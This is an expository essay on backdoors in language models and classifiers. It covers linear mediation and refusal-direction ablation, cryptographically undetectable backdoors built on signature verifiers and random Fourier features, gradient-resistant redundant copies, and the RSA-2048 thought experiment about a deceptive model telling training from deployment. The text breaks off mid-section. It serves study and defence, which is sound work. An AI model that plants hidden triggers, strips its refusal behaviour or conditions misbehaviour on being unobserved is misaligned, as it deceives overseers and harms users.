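# Cryptographically undetectable backdoors and the linear mediation of conditional behaviour in language models

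## What linear mediation and undetectability mean

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden conditional behaviour. The model acts normally on almost every input, but when an input meets a secret condition, it does something else, chosen by whoever planted the backdoor. For example, in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) trained language models to write a secret API key into code whenever the request contained a hidden cue, and to write ordinary code otherwise. An attacker can plant a backdoor by slipping examples into the training data, tampering with the randomness that training starts from, or editing the model's weights directly.

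A trigger is an input that meets the condition, or the change that makes an input meet it. The verifier is the function that sorts inputs into triggers and non-triggers, and the accept bit is its yes-or-no result, held as a value somewhere inside the network. Researchers usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears. A high ASR is not enough for a backdoor. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a model that misbehaves on every input has a perfect ASR but does not implement the verifier.

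Two findings about backdoors seem hard to reconcile. Kim and colleagues found that a single direction in the space of a model's internal values largely captures the planted behaviour, and that editing the weights to remove this direction mostly switches the backdoor off. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) constructs backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with access to all the weights, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. If one direction can carry a whole behaviour, it is not obvious why an inspector with all the weights could not find the backdoor by looking for that direction. Much depends on what "carry" and "detect" mean, and on what information the inspector has.

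### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which in a mid-sized model has a few thousand entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two components: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network called an MLP, which works on each token separately. Neither component replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back. Writing $x^{(l)}$ for the vector of one token at the start of layer $l$, and leaving out some normalisation steps,

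$$\tilde{x}^{(l)} = x^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}, \qquad x^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}^{(l)}).$$

This running total is the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is an activation. After the last layer, a linear map called the unembedding turns the activation into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A final step converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

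Every part of the model reads from and writes to the same vector, so we can ask what the model stores along one direction of it. A direction is a unit vector $\hat{r}$, and the component of an activation $h$ along it is the number $\hat{r}\cdot h$. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions, with a larger component meaning more of the concept.

### Two tests for a mediating direction

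A behaviour is linearly mediated when it passes through a small number of directions in activation space before the output layer. Two interventions test whether this is the case.

Ablation removes the component along the direction:

$$h' = h - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}\cdot h).$$

The new activation has zero component along $\hat{r}$ and matches the old one in every perpendicular direction. If the behaviour stops, the direction was necessary for it. The companion test starts from an input on which the behaviour does not occur and adds a vector $r$ pointing along $\hat{r}$, giving $h' = h + r$. If the behaviour now appears, the direction is sufficient to produce it. Both tests extend to a subspace spanned by several perpendicular directions, with the experimenter removing or adding the components along all of them. The subspace has to be small for the result to be informative, because ablating all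 of the model's few thousand dimensions would stop every behaviour it has.

Neither test supplies the direction. The usual estimate is the difference of means, which is the average activation on inputs that produce the behaviour minus the average on inputs that do not. For a backdoor, the two sets of inputs are triggered and clean.

Suppose a toy model's three-dimensional activations at some layer average $(1, 2, 2)$ on clean inputs and $(4, 6, 2)$ on triggered inputs. The difference of means is $r = (3, 4, 0)$, which has length 5, so $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Suppose also that the later layers produce the hidden behaviour whenever the activation's component along $\hat{r}$ exceeds 4.

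- A triggered input with activation $(5, 5, 1)$ has component $0.6\cdot 5 + 0.8\cdot 5 = 7$, so the backdoor fires. Ablation subtracts $7\hat{r} = (4.2, 5.6, 0)$ and leaves $(0.8, -0.6, 1)$. The component is now 0 and the backdoor stays silent.
- A clean input with activation $(1, 2, 3)$ has component 2.2. Adding $r$ gives $(4, 6, 3)$, with component 7.2, and the backdoor fires without any trigger.

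The pair of tests in this form comes from work on refusal, the behaviour by which a chat model declines a harmful request. Refusal is also conditional, but its condition is not secret. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model they averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each of the last few token positions of the prompt, which gave many candidate directions. They then scored the candidates on separate validation prompts. A candidate had to induce refusal when added to the activations on harmless prompts, and ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts nearly unchanged. Of the candidates that met both requirements, they kept the one whose ablation reduced refusal most.

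Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer and token position, so that no later component could write it back into the stream, but they added the vector only at the layer it came from. Ablation sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests across the models. Addition made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, a small Google model, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues also showed that ablation is equivalent to permanently removing the direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, and Kim and colleagues built their backdoor removal on an edit of that kind. The formulas have hardly changed since. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for instance, uses both to check a refusal direction before measuring how strongly various questions align with it.

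Mediation comes in degrees. Adding the refusal direction to Llama-3 8B raised the average log-odds of refusing harmless prompts to 7.7, which is near certainty, but in Llama-3 70B the average was only 0.13, or about even odds. The effect of ablation also depended on context. Llama-2 7B, edited to remove the direction, got past refusal on 79.9% of 159 harmful benchmark requests with no system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), but on only 22.6% with the developer's default one. Arditi and colleagues found that the same system prompt had little effect on another model family and left the discrepancy unexplained. A claim that a direction mediates a behaviour therefore covers only the inputs tested. Arditi and colleagues also regard their extraction method as a heuristic that proves a direction exists, not as the best way to find one.

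Ablation can also push activations to values that the model may rarely see. In the toy example, clean inputs have an average component of 2.2, but ablation sets the component to 0 for every input, clean or triggered. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) argues that zeroing a component doesn't guarantee a meaningful point in activation space, and reports that one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense when ablated. Nonsense also contains no refusals or backdoor behaviour, so showing that the behaviour stopped proves little unless the model still works. Kim and colleagues reduce the problem by first removing from the difference of means its component along the clean average. The clean average then has component zero along the resulting direction, so ablation leaves it unchanged.

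### Why the output does not count

Without the words "before the output layer", the definition would be trivial. Suppose a backdoor makes the model begin its answer with a particular token. The token's logit is (normalisation aside) the dot product of the final activation with a fixed vector, the token's unembedding vector. Ablating that vector's direction at the last layer sets the logit to zero for every input, and adding a large multiple of the vector makes the token the most probable one. Both tests would therefore succeed for any backdoor with that output, however complicated its verifier. This is even clearer for a classifier that compares a single score with a threshold, because its output depends only on that score.

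Arditi and colleagues excluded such trivial mediators by considering only directions from the first 80% of the layers. Otherwise, they reasoned, one could disable refusal just by blocking the tokens that refusals tend to begin with, such as the "I" of "I cannot". The directions they selected ranged from layer 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B to layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B, just under the limit. The 80% cutoff is a convention, and a direction just below it may still be close to the output. A mediator is interesting when the network has already computed whether to trigger the behaviour but still has computation left to do.

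### Efficient observers

A definition of undetectability has to limit the observer's running time. A backdoored model differs from its clean counterpart on some inputs, so an observer with unlimited time could find the difference by trying every input. Cryptographers therefore restrict the observer to efficient algorithms, which may make random choices. They give each construction a security parameter $n$, which can be thought of as the length of a secret key, and call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. With $n = 256$, an algorithm that takes $n^3$ steps needs about 17 million of them, while one that tries all $2^n$ keys needs about $10^{77}$.

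Now imagine a game. Somebody flips a coin, trains a clean model on heads and plants a backdoor on tails, and hands the model to an algorithm $A$, which outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". If $A$ outputs 1 equally often in both cases, it has learned nothing, even if it always outputs 1. Its advantage is the gap between the two frequencies. Let $P_n$ and $Q_n$ be two distributions for each value of $n$. The two families are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient $A$,

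$$\left|\Pr_{Z\sim P_n}[A(Z)=1]-\Pr_{Z\sim Q_n}[A(Z)=1]\right|\le n^{-\omega(1)}.$$

The right-hand side stands for a negligible quantity, meaning one that eventually falls below $1/n$, $1/n^2$, $1/n^3$ and every other inverse power of $n$. It must be this small because an observer who could examine many models from the same source might otherwise turn a slight advantage into near certainty.

Nobody can currently prove such a statement without unproven assumptions. The theorems show that any efficient algorithm for telling the two distributions apart could be used to efficiently solve some problem that cryptographers believe is hard, such as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices.

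### Backdoor and Activate

Goldwasser and colleagues explain the definitions using the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train its loan classifier. A malicious company might keep the ability to get any application approved by altering a few insignificant digits of the requested amount, and sell this service to applicants.

Formally, a backdoor is a pair of algorithms. The first, **Backdoor**, is a training procedure that draws examples from a data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and returns a classifier $\tilde{h}$ and a backdoor key, the secret that lets its holder make triggers. The second, **Activate**, takes an input $x$ and the key and returns an altered input $x'$ within a fixed distance $\gamma$ of $x$. The pair must satisfy $\tilde{h}(x') = -\tilde{h}(x)$, so the alteration flips the classifier's decision. For models that output a number between −1 and 1, the key holder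 also chooses one of the two extremes, and the output must be close to it.

The definition's third algorithm, **Train**, is the honest procedure that the bank thinks it has paid for. A backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution, the classifiers that Backdoor returns are computationally indistinguishable, to an observer without the key, from those that Train returns. The backdoored classifier must therefore be about as accurate as an honest one on ordinary data, since otherwise the bank could detect the backdoor by measuring accuracy. Triggers must also be vanishingly rare in that data.

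How much the observer can see makes a large difference, and Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish three versions:

- Under statistic-access undetectability, the weakest, the observer learns only averages over the data, such as the classifier's error rate. This is the bank that checks accuracy on a held-out set and stops there.
- Under black-box undetectability the observer can feed the classifier any inputs it likes and read the outputs, but cannot look inside. The best-known example is a backdoor that checks a digital signature hidden in the input.
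- Under white-box undetectability the observer receives the complete description, with every weight and connection.

White-box undetectability implies black-box undetectability, because an observer who has the weights can run the model on any input, but the reverse does not hold. Here, "black-box" and "white-box" describe the access of the person looking for the backdoor, whereas much of the literature on attacks uses them for the attacker's access.

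These definitions are stricter than everyday usage. Researchers often call a backdoor undetectable or stealthy because it got past the detectors available at the time, and Goldwasser and colleagues complain that this produces a cat-and-mouse game. Their own definition also covers detectors that nobody has invented yet. But it applies to procedures as their parameters grow, so a single network with fixed weights cannot be undetectable in the formal sense. It can only be a sample from a procedure that is. What the theorem implies for a network of a given size depends on how hard the underlying problem is at that size.

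### Three questions to ask of every backdoor

With both vocabularies in place, the puzzle breaks up into separate questions.

1. **Existence.** Does a mediating direction (or small subspace) exist?
2. **Search from the model alone.** Can an efficient observer find it with the weights and clean inputs, but no triggers?
3. **Search with triggers.** Can an efficient observer find it with the weights and some triggered inputs?

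Whether a direction exists in a particular network doesn't depend on whether anyone can establish it. Showing that one exists is straightforward, since a single example that passes both tests is enough. Showing that none exists is much harder, because even if the difference of means fails, some other direction might still work.

Undetectability theorems mostly concern what can be found by searching the model alone, and they do not settle whether a linear mediator exists. A model could satisfy the white-box definition and still have its hidden behaviour mediated by a single direction that nobody can identify. A backdoor with no linear mediator could also be easy to detect, for example if the attacker added a conspicuous extra circuit to the network.

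White-box undetectability rules out recognising a direction as a backdoor's from the model alone, but it does not by itself rule out an algorithm naming the right direction. Suppose that a planting procedure always routes the hidden behaviour through the seventh coordinate of the residual stream at layer ten, and that clean models use the same coordinate for something harmless. An algorithm that always names this coordinate, without looking at the weights, is right for every backdoored model but cannot detect backdoors, because it gives the same answer for clean models. A defender who ablated the coordinate in every model would disable the backdoor without learning whether there had been one, but would also impair whatever the clean models used the coordinate for. Goldwasser and colleagues see promise in defences that neutralise backdoors without detecting them. One that they analyse averages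 a model's outputs over noisy copies of each input, which works if the defender knows roughly how much the key holder alters the input.

Nearly all the experiments that find a single direction use search with triggers, because the difference of means needs triggered inputs to average over. Kim and colleagues assume that the defender already knows the trigger and can insert it into any prompt. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) estimates its directions from pairs of clean and triggered images and states that the method is not meant as a defence, since a defender would not realistically know the trigger in advance. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) uses the same difference of means, scaled to length one, and the resulting direction is specific to one model and one trigger. An observer who has one trigger may therefore learn little about others that cause the same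 behaviour.

"Holding triggered inputs" can mean anything from knowing the exact rule that inserts the trigger to having three suspicious prompts from a server log. Kaneko separates the problem of obtaining representative triggered inputs from the problem of learning the verifier from them, and notes that access to the weights does not by itself provide the inputs, which an attacker can make scarce. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing the verifier from noticing that a backdoor is present, eliciting a single trigger, and removing the behaviour without identifying its condition. Ablation belongs to the last of these, since it can remove the behaviour completely without revealing which inputs were triggers.

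Goldwasser and colleagues define a property called non-replicability for observers who see triggers. The definition compares two efficient adversaries. One has the backdoored model and can request triggered versions of as many inputs as it has time for, while the other has only the model. The backdoor is non-replicable if the first adversary is at most negligibly better than the second at producing a new pair of nearby inputs that the model classifies differently. Returning a trigger it has already received does not count. The definition is comparative because classifiers often have such pairs even without a backdoor. Non-replicability limits the forging of new triggers, but it does not prevent an observer from averaging the activations on the triggers already received, subtracting the clean average, and testing the effect of ablating the result.

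## A backdoor that checks a digital signature

An attacker who wants to be the only person able to trigger a backdoor needs a check that is easy to run but hard for anyone else to pass. Digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update comes from them, provide such a check, and Goldwasser and colleagues used them to build their first backdoor. They start with a cruder check that involves no cryptography, which makes it easier to see how the backdoor is built.

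### The checksum version

Take a finished neural network $N$ that classifies inputs with $d$ coordinates. Divide the coordinates into $n$ groups $I_1, \dots, I_n$ of nearly equal size, and draw a secret string of bits $c_1, \dots, c_n$ at random. In each group, count the coordinates that are not negative and record whether the count is odd (1) or even (0). This bit is the group's parity. The checksum accepts an input if every group's parity matches its secret bit:

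$$C(x)=\bigwedge_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\bigoplus_{j\in I_i}\mathrm{sgn}(x_j)=c_i\Big).$$

Here $\mathrm{sgn}$ is 1 for non-negative numbers and 0 for negative ones, $\bigoplus$ computes the parity of a set of bits, and $\bigwedge$ requires all $n$ conditions to hold.

For any fixed input, each parity has an even chance of matching its random secret bit, so the checksum accepts with probability $2^{-n}$. With $n = 2048$, the value that Goldwasser and colleagues give as an example, ordinary test data will almost certainly not contain an accepted input. But anyone who knows the secret string can make any input pass by flipping the sign of one coordinate in each group whose parity doesn't match. Suppose nine coordinates fall into three groups with sign bits 110, 010 and 100. Their parities are 0, 1 and 1. If the secret string is 1, 1, 0, flipping one sign in the first group and one in the last makes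 the input pass.

The backdoored network runs this check alongside $N$ and ends in a selector, which outputs $N(x)$ if the check fails and the sign of one designated coordinate if it passes. The key holder sets that sign along with the others, and can therefore force either label by flipping at most $n+1$ signs, without changing the size of any coordinate.

Anyone who reads a network with this backdoor can see the check and copy out the secret string. Triggers also reveal the string, because the group parities of an accepted input are the string. An observer who knows the grouping needs only one trigger, and one who doesn't can recover the $n$ equations by linear algebra from a large enough collection of triggers.

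### Replacing the checksum with a signature

A digital signature scheme consists of three algorithms. Key generation produces a private signing key $\mathsf{sk}$ and a public verification key $\mathsf{vk}$. **Sign** takes $\mathsf{sk}$ and a message and returns a signature $\sigma$. **Verify** takes $\mathsf{vk}$, a message and a signature, and accepts or rejects. Security is defined by a game in which an attacker receives $\mathsf{vk}$ and can request signatures on as many messages of its choice as its running time allows. The attacker wins if it produces a message–signature pair that **Verify** accepts and that it did not receive from these requests. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if every efficient attacker wins with negligible probability. "Strongly" means that even a new signature on a message the attacker has already had signed counts as a win.

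Goldwasser and colleagues treat the classifier's input as a string of bits with three parts, $x = (w, y, \sigma)$. The signature $\sigma$ takes up $n$ bits, $y$ is a single bit, and $w$ is everything else. Given any model $h$ with outputs between −1 and 1, the backdoored model is

$$\tilde{h}(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \mathrm{Verify}(\mathsf{vk},(w,y),\sigma)\text{ accepts}\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

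The backdoor key is $\mathsf{sk}$. To force an output, the key holder sets $y$ to 0 for +1 or to 1 for −1, signs the message $(w, y)$, and writes the signature into the last $n$ bits. This changes at most $n+1$ bits. When the inputs are real numbers, the signs of the coordinates can carry the bits, as in the checksum version.

The input must be longer than $n+1$ bits, and signatures typically run to hundreds of bits. A photograph has room for one, but a loan form with twenty fields may not. Each signature is valid only for the message it signs, so a signature copied from one photograph to another will not work. A small disturbance to the signature bits makes verification fail, but Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes, which add redundancy for repairing damaged bits, would let triggers survive some noise.

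Their theorem states that if strongly unforgeable signature schemes exist, then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that is both black-box undetectable and non-replicable. Cryptographers have proved that such schemes exist if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography needs at least the assumption that such functions exist. The theorem covers every training procedure because the construction doesn't depend on how $h$ works or what data it learned from.

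### Why testing does not reveal it

The proof of black-box undetectability turns any successful detector into a forger. Suppose an efficient algorithm $A$ can distinguish $\tilde{h}$ from $h$ by querying them. The two models give the same answer to every input that lacks a valid signature, so $A$ gets no useful information until it submits an input that has one. The probability that it does so must be at least its advantage. Now consider a forger who holds only $\mathsf{vk}$. The forger trains a classifier honestly, attaches the verifier, runs $A$ on the result, and checks every query that $A$ makes with Verify. Whenever a query passes, the forger has a valid signature that the key holder never issued. Unforgeability makes the forger's chance of success negligible, so the advantage of $A$ is negligible too.

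By the same reasoning, even an observer who has all the weights, including the public key $\mathsf{vk}$, cannot efficiently find an input on which $\tilde{h}$ and $h$ differ. Reading the weights can reveal that the network checks for a signature, but it does not help anyone produce a valid one.

Non-replicability also follows from unforgeability. However many triggers an efficient adversary has requested, it cannot produce a new input with a valid signature, because that would be a forgery. Anything it finds must therefore be an ordinary weakness of $h$, which a second adversary could have found without triggers. The second adversary generates its own pair of keys, replaces the model's verification key with its own, and runs the first adversary on the altered model, using the matching signing key to answer every request for a trigger. The resulting input carries no valid signature, so it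 works equally well on the original model.

An adversarial example is a small change to an input that flips the classifier's decision. Even if honest training produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, every input would have one after the backdoor was added. No efficient search could find these examples without the key, so the classifier would look perfectly robust to a tester. Goldwasser and colleagues present this as an obstacle to certifying robustness in general, and it is hard to overcome for testers who can only query the model.

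### Fitting the check into a few layers

A network with only a few layers can verify a signature, even if verification takes many sequential steps. Goldwasser and colleagues first give a general construction, which modifies any signature scheme so that a signature includes a transcript of its own verification, with every intermediate value written out. The network then only has to check that each step follows from the ones before it. It can check all the steps in parallel and combine the results with a single AND unit. Attaching such a verifier to a network of depth $d$ gives a network of depth $\max(c, d)$, where $c$ is a constant.

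Their second answer uses a signature scheme based on lattices. A signature on a message $m \in \{0,1\}^k$ is a string of bits $\sigma \in \{0,1\}^\ell$ that satisfies a set of equations

$$m \cdot A_i \cdot \sigma = u_i \pmod q, \qquad i = 1, \dots, n,$$

in which the matrices $A_i$ and the numbers $u_i$ belong to the verification key. If the entries of $\sigma$ could be any numbers, ordinary linear algebra would solve the system. Requiring them to be 0 or 1 is what makes forgery as hard as certain lattice problems, and a forger can't even find a $\sigma$ that satisfies every equation approximately.

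A network of depth 4 can check these equations. The first layer multiplies every bit of the message by every bit of the signature. Each unit in the second layer computes $z$, the left side of one equation minus the right, and outputs $\sin(\pi z/q)$. This is 0 exactly when $z$ is a multiple of $q$, and near 0 when $z$ is near a multiple. With $q = 8$, for example, $z = 16$ gives 0 and passes, while $z = 3$ gives about 0.92 and fails. The third layer turns values near 0 into 1 and all others into 0. The fourth layer takes the AND of the results for all the equations and outputs it as the accept bit.

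The low depth requires a wide network. A message and a signature of 1,000 bits each already need a million products in the first layer. Units that compute sines are unusual, so a block of them may look odd in a network. Goldwasser and colleagues chose this scheme because its circuits resemble naturally trained networks more than an arbitrary verification routine would, but they could not use this resemblance to prove that the backdoor is undetectable. Kaneko notes that researchers have also written cryptographic checks directly into transformer weights.

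### Where the network stores the decision

Goldwasser and colleagues do not discuss directions or ablation, so the following analysis is an inference from their construction and not a result of theirs. Let $v$ be the accept bit and let $t = (-1)^y$ be the output that the key holder has chosen. Then

$$\tilde{h}(x) = (1-v)\cdot h(x) + v\cdot t.$$

Suppose the bank's model gives an applicant −0.8, a rejection. With a valid signature and $y = 0$, we have $v = 1$ and $t = 1$, and the output is 1, an approval. If we set $v$ to 0 and change nothing else, the output goes back to −0.8.

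The backdoor can be linearly mediated even though $v$ is a highly nonlinear function of the input, because linear mediation concerns activations. Changing one bit of a valid signature almost always turns $v$ from 1 to 0, and no weighted sum of the input bits could tell valid signatures from random strings. But if the network stores $v$ plainly, as the value of one unit, then the direction along that unit mediates the backdoor. Ablating this direction sets $v$ to 0 for every input, which disables the backdoor. Adding it to the activations of a clean input sets $v$ to 1, and the output becomes $t$ without any signature. The construction therefore passes both tests. The ablation has no side effects on clean inputs, where $v$ is already 0, whereas ablating a refusal direction usually has some. A small gap remains because ablation on a trigger restores $h(x')$, the honest model's output on the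 altered input, which can differ from $h(x)$ if $h$ is sensitive to the bits that the signature replaced.

This mediator is more than a restatement of the output, because ablating $v$ leaves the classifier's ordinary decisions intact, whereas ablating the single number that the classifier outputs would destroy them as well. The network can also compute $v$ early. With fifty layers, a verifier of depth 4 can finish by the fourth, and the remaining layers only need to carry its result forward to the selector.

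No theorem prevents an inspector who has the weights but no triggers from finding the direction. Goldwasser and colleagues state that they make no effort to hide the signature scheme from a white-box observer, and a patient reader could trace the selector back to $v$, though obfuscating the verifier can make this harder. Statistical methods can't find the direction, because $v$ is 0 on every input the inspector can supply and so contributes nothing to any average or to any measure of how activations vary. A difference of means, for example, needs activations with $v = 1$, and nobody can produce those by running the network on inputs without a valid signature.

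A value that is always 0 on clean data may be a clue. An inspector could collect activations on such data, find every direction along which they are exactly zero, and ablate them all. This wouldn't change the model's behaviour on that data, and it would remove a plainly stored $v$ without anyone having to recognise it. But it might not work, because a designer could mix $v$ with some ordinary signal so that activations along its direction are no longer always zero.

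An inspector can also edit activations directly, even without being able to forge a signature. Setting each unit to 1 in turn and watching the output would find $v$ quickly. Unforgeability limits only the inputs an inspector can construct, so it doesn't stop someone with access to the network's internals from changing a value after the verifier has computed it.

An inspector who has even one trigger can easily find the direction $v$. Flipping a single bit of the trigger's signature makes verification fail and leaves the rest of the input unchanged. After the verifier's last layer, the activations of the two runs differ along $v$ and by any small response the classifier has to the changed bit. Averaging over a few such pairs isolates the direction more cleanly than the usual comparison of triggered and clean inputs, which differ in many other ways. The inspector can then remove the backdoor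 entirely, but still can't make a new trigger.

### Copies that resist fine-tuning

A client who suspects a backdoor but can't find it might train the model further in the hope of damaging it. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that most natural versions of the signature backdoor would survive this. The client has no triggers, so the verifier rejects every example in the further training. If the verifier's last unit has a threshold, or is a ReLU (a unit that outputs zero whenever its input is negative), tiny changes to the verifier's weights don't affect the output when it rejects. Gradient descent adjusts weights according to such effects, so it updates the classifier but leaves the verifier unchanged.

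They then prove something much more general. Call a network persistent for a loss function if the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights is zero, so that gradient descent never moves it. Every network $N$ made of threshold units can be converted into a network $N'$ that computes the same function, is only a constant factor larger and one layer deeper, and is persistent for every loss. To build $N'$, put three copies of $N$ side by side, all reading the same input, and add an output unit that takes a majority vote:

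$$1\cdot o_1 + 1\cdot o_2 + 1\cdot o_3 \ge \tfrac{3}{2},$$

where $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ are the copies' outputs, each 0 or 1.

The proof works because a gradient measures the effect of changing each weight separately. Changing one weight inside a copy can alter only that copy's vote, and the other two copies outvote it. The final unit has room for change too, because the three votes agree. Its threshold could be anywhere strictly between 0 and 3, or any one coefficient could be anything above −½, and the output would be the same. A small change to any single weight therefore has no effect, so every entry of the gradient is zero and gradient descent changes nothing.

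The theorem implies that gradient training leaves the whole network unchanged, including its honest part. A client who tried to fine-tune $N'$ for a new task would see the loss stay constant, which ought to raise suspicion. The signature backdoor without the copies would be less conspicuous, because its classifier can still be trained normally. The proof covers only changes that follow the gradient of a loss computed from the network's outputs. The three copies give much less protection against random changes to many weights at once.

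This redundancy also affects the search for a direction. If $N$ contains the signature backdoor, each copy has its own accept bit, and a trigger sets $(v_1, v_2, v_3)$ to $(1, 1, 1)$. Ablating $v_1$ alone leaves $(0, 1, 1)$. One copy returns to the honest answer, but the other two still output the attacker's choice, so the backdoor still fires. From this test, one might conclude that no single direction mediates the behaviour.

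That conclusion would be wrong, because ablating the direction $\hat{r} = (1,1,1)/\sqrt{3}$ removes the backdoor. The activation $(1,1,1)$ lies entirely along $\hat{r}$, so ablation leaves $(0,0,0)$ and all three copies return the honest answer. The copies hold the same value on every input, so all the information about $v$ lies on one line. A difference of means would find this line, because subtracting the clean average from the triggered one gives $(1,1,1)$. Three copies at three different depths would be slightly harder to remove, since an earlier ablation doesn't affect a copy computed later, but ablating a three-dimensional subspace would still be enough.

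Redundancy hinders an inspector more when they have no triggers. Forcing a single accept bit to 1 now changes only one vote and leaves the output the same, so testing units one at a time finds nothing. The inspector has to force two accept bits at once, and a layer with 4,000 units has about 8 million pairs to try. That search is tedious but feasible, though it grows quickly with the number of copies. With 21 copies, a majority takes 11, and trying every group of 11 units is infeasible.

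### A trigger that nobody has yet

The signature backdoor has an owner, who made the keys, but AI safety researchers have also discussed a version with no owner. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), a post on the Alignment Forum, considers adversarial training as a safeguard. A second system searches for inputs on which a model behaves unacceptably, and training penalises the model for each one. The worry is that a deceptive model, which behaves well in training because it is trying to look safe, would look for a way to tell training from deployment.

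The post credits Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, with the example of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. RSA-2048 is a public 617-digit number from a factoring competition, and it is the product of two large primes. Nobody has published its factors, though somebody probably will one day. Until then, the model would pass any adversarial training, because the adversary would have to factor the number to produce an input that triggers the misbehaviour. Checking the factors is simple, since it only requires multiplying two numbers and comparing the result with a constant. According to the post, the same trick works with any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy.

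Signatures differ from the RSA-2048 example. An attacker with a signing key can make a separate trigger for every input, and no trigger helps anyone make another. The factors of RSA-2048 are a single password that works on every input, and anyone can use it once it is public. The security argument for RSA-2048 is also looser. Unforgeability is defined for a procedure that generates fresh keys of growing length, but RSA-2048 is one fixed number, so a very short program that prints its factors exists, though nobody knows which program it is. The example is also a thought experiment about what a deceptive model might do, and offers no evidence that training produces such models.

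The accept-bit analysis applies here unchanged. The model has to store whether the product matched, and if it stores this plainly, an inspector can set the value without factoring anything. A participant in *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*, an online discussion of the same example, suggested testing for backdoors by letting the adversary make limited changes to the model's internals, because a circuit for "if RSA-2048 is factored, do bad" would be easy to turn into "do bad". But the participant noted that a harmless model may contain a circuit that predicts what a hostile opponent would do, and an adversary with access to the internals could make this circuit drive the model's own actions. The test would then flag a useful ability as a backdoor.

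That objection seems right, and it applies to the addition test in general. Pushing activations far enough will make almost any model misbehave, so bad behaviour caused by an internal change is weak evidence of a hidden condition. Better evidence would be that some input could cause the same change. For RSA-2048, the adversary can prove that such an input exists without having it, because the number is not prime and so must have factors. The 2019 post points out that a deceptive model could instead have a condition that nobody knows to be satisfiable, such as a text whose SHA-512 hash, a 512-bit fingerprint, is all zeros. Such a text almost certainly exists, but there is no proof, so an adversary who found the accept bit could not show that any input would ever set it.

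## A secret direction hidden in random weights

Anyone who reads the weights of a network with the signature backdoor can see that it checks for something. Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor with no visible check. The attacker runs exactly the training algorithm the client asked for, on the client's data, and cheats only when drawing the random numbers the algorithm starts from. This backdoor is white-box undetectable, even to an observer who also has the training data and the random numbers.

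### Random Fourier features

The client's algorithm in this construction is random Fourier features, a method Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht analysed in 2007. It produces a network with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and fixed. Training changes only the output weights, which combine the hidden units into a score. With enough hidden units, such a network performs about as well as kernel methods, which classify a new input by its similarity to the training examples.

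Suppose inputs have $d$ coordinates and the hidden layer has $m$ units. For each unit $i$, the algorithm draws a vector $g_i$ of $d$ independent standard normal numbers and a phase $b_i$ between 0 and 1. The unit's output, called a feature, is

$$\phi_i(x)=\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big),$$

where $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ is the dot product. The algorithm then fits output weights $w_1,\dots,w_m$ to the data, and the classifier is

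$$h(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^m w_i\,\phi_i(x)\Big).$$

The construction works with any efficient procedure for fitting the output weights, including procedures designed to make the classifier robust to adversarial examples.

### Flipping every feature at once

A cosine of this form repeats whenever the quantity in the inner brackets grows by 1, and it changes sign whenever that quantity grows by one half. So if $\langle g_i,s\rangle$ is a half-integer (such as 0.5, −1.5 or 3.5) for some vector $s$, adding $s$ to any input flips the sign of feature $i$. For example, if the bracket equals 0.1 on some input, the feature is $\cos 36^\circ$, about 0.8. If $\langle g_i,s\rangle=3.5$, adding $s$ raises the bracket to 3.6, and the feature becomes $\cos 216^\circ$, about −0.8.

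The attacker arranges for one secret vector $s$ to have this property for every unit in the layer. Imagine a network with three features, which take the values $(0.8, -0.5, 0.3)$ on a loan application, and output weights $(1, -1, 2)$. The score is

$$0.8\cdot 1+(-0.5)\cdot(-1)+0.3\cdot 2=1.9,$$

so the classifier approves the loan. On the altered application the features are $(-0.8, 0.5, -0.3)$, the score is −1.9, and the classifier rejects it. The backdoor key is $s$ itself, and adding it to an input reverses the decision in either direction.

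In the actual construction the dot products are only very close to half-integers, so each feature flips with a small error. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the classifier's score never comes too close to zero, and the attacker makes the errors small enough that they cannot affect the score's sign. The assumption is mild, because ordinary methods for finding adversarial examples need no key to flip inputs very near the decision boundary.

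### Why the weights look Gaussian

The attacker chooses $s$, then draws the vectors $g_i$ from a distribution in which $\langle g_i,s\rangle$ is nearly always close to a half-integer. The points $g_i$ therefore lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to $s$, which is why cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes".

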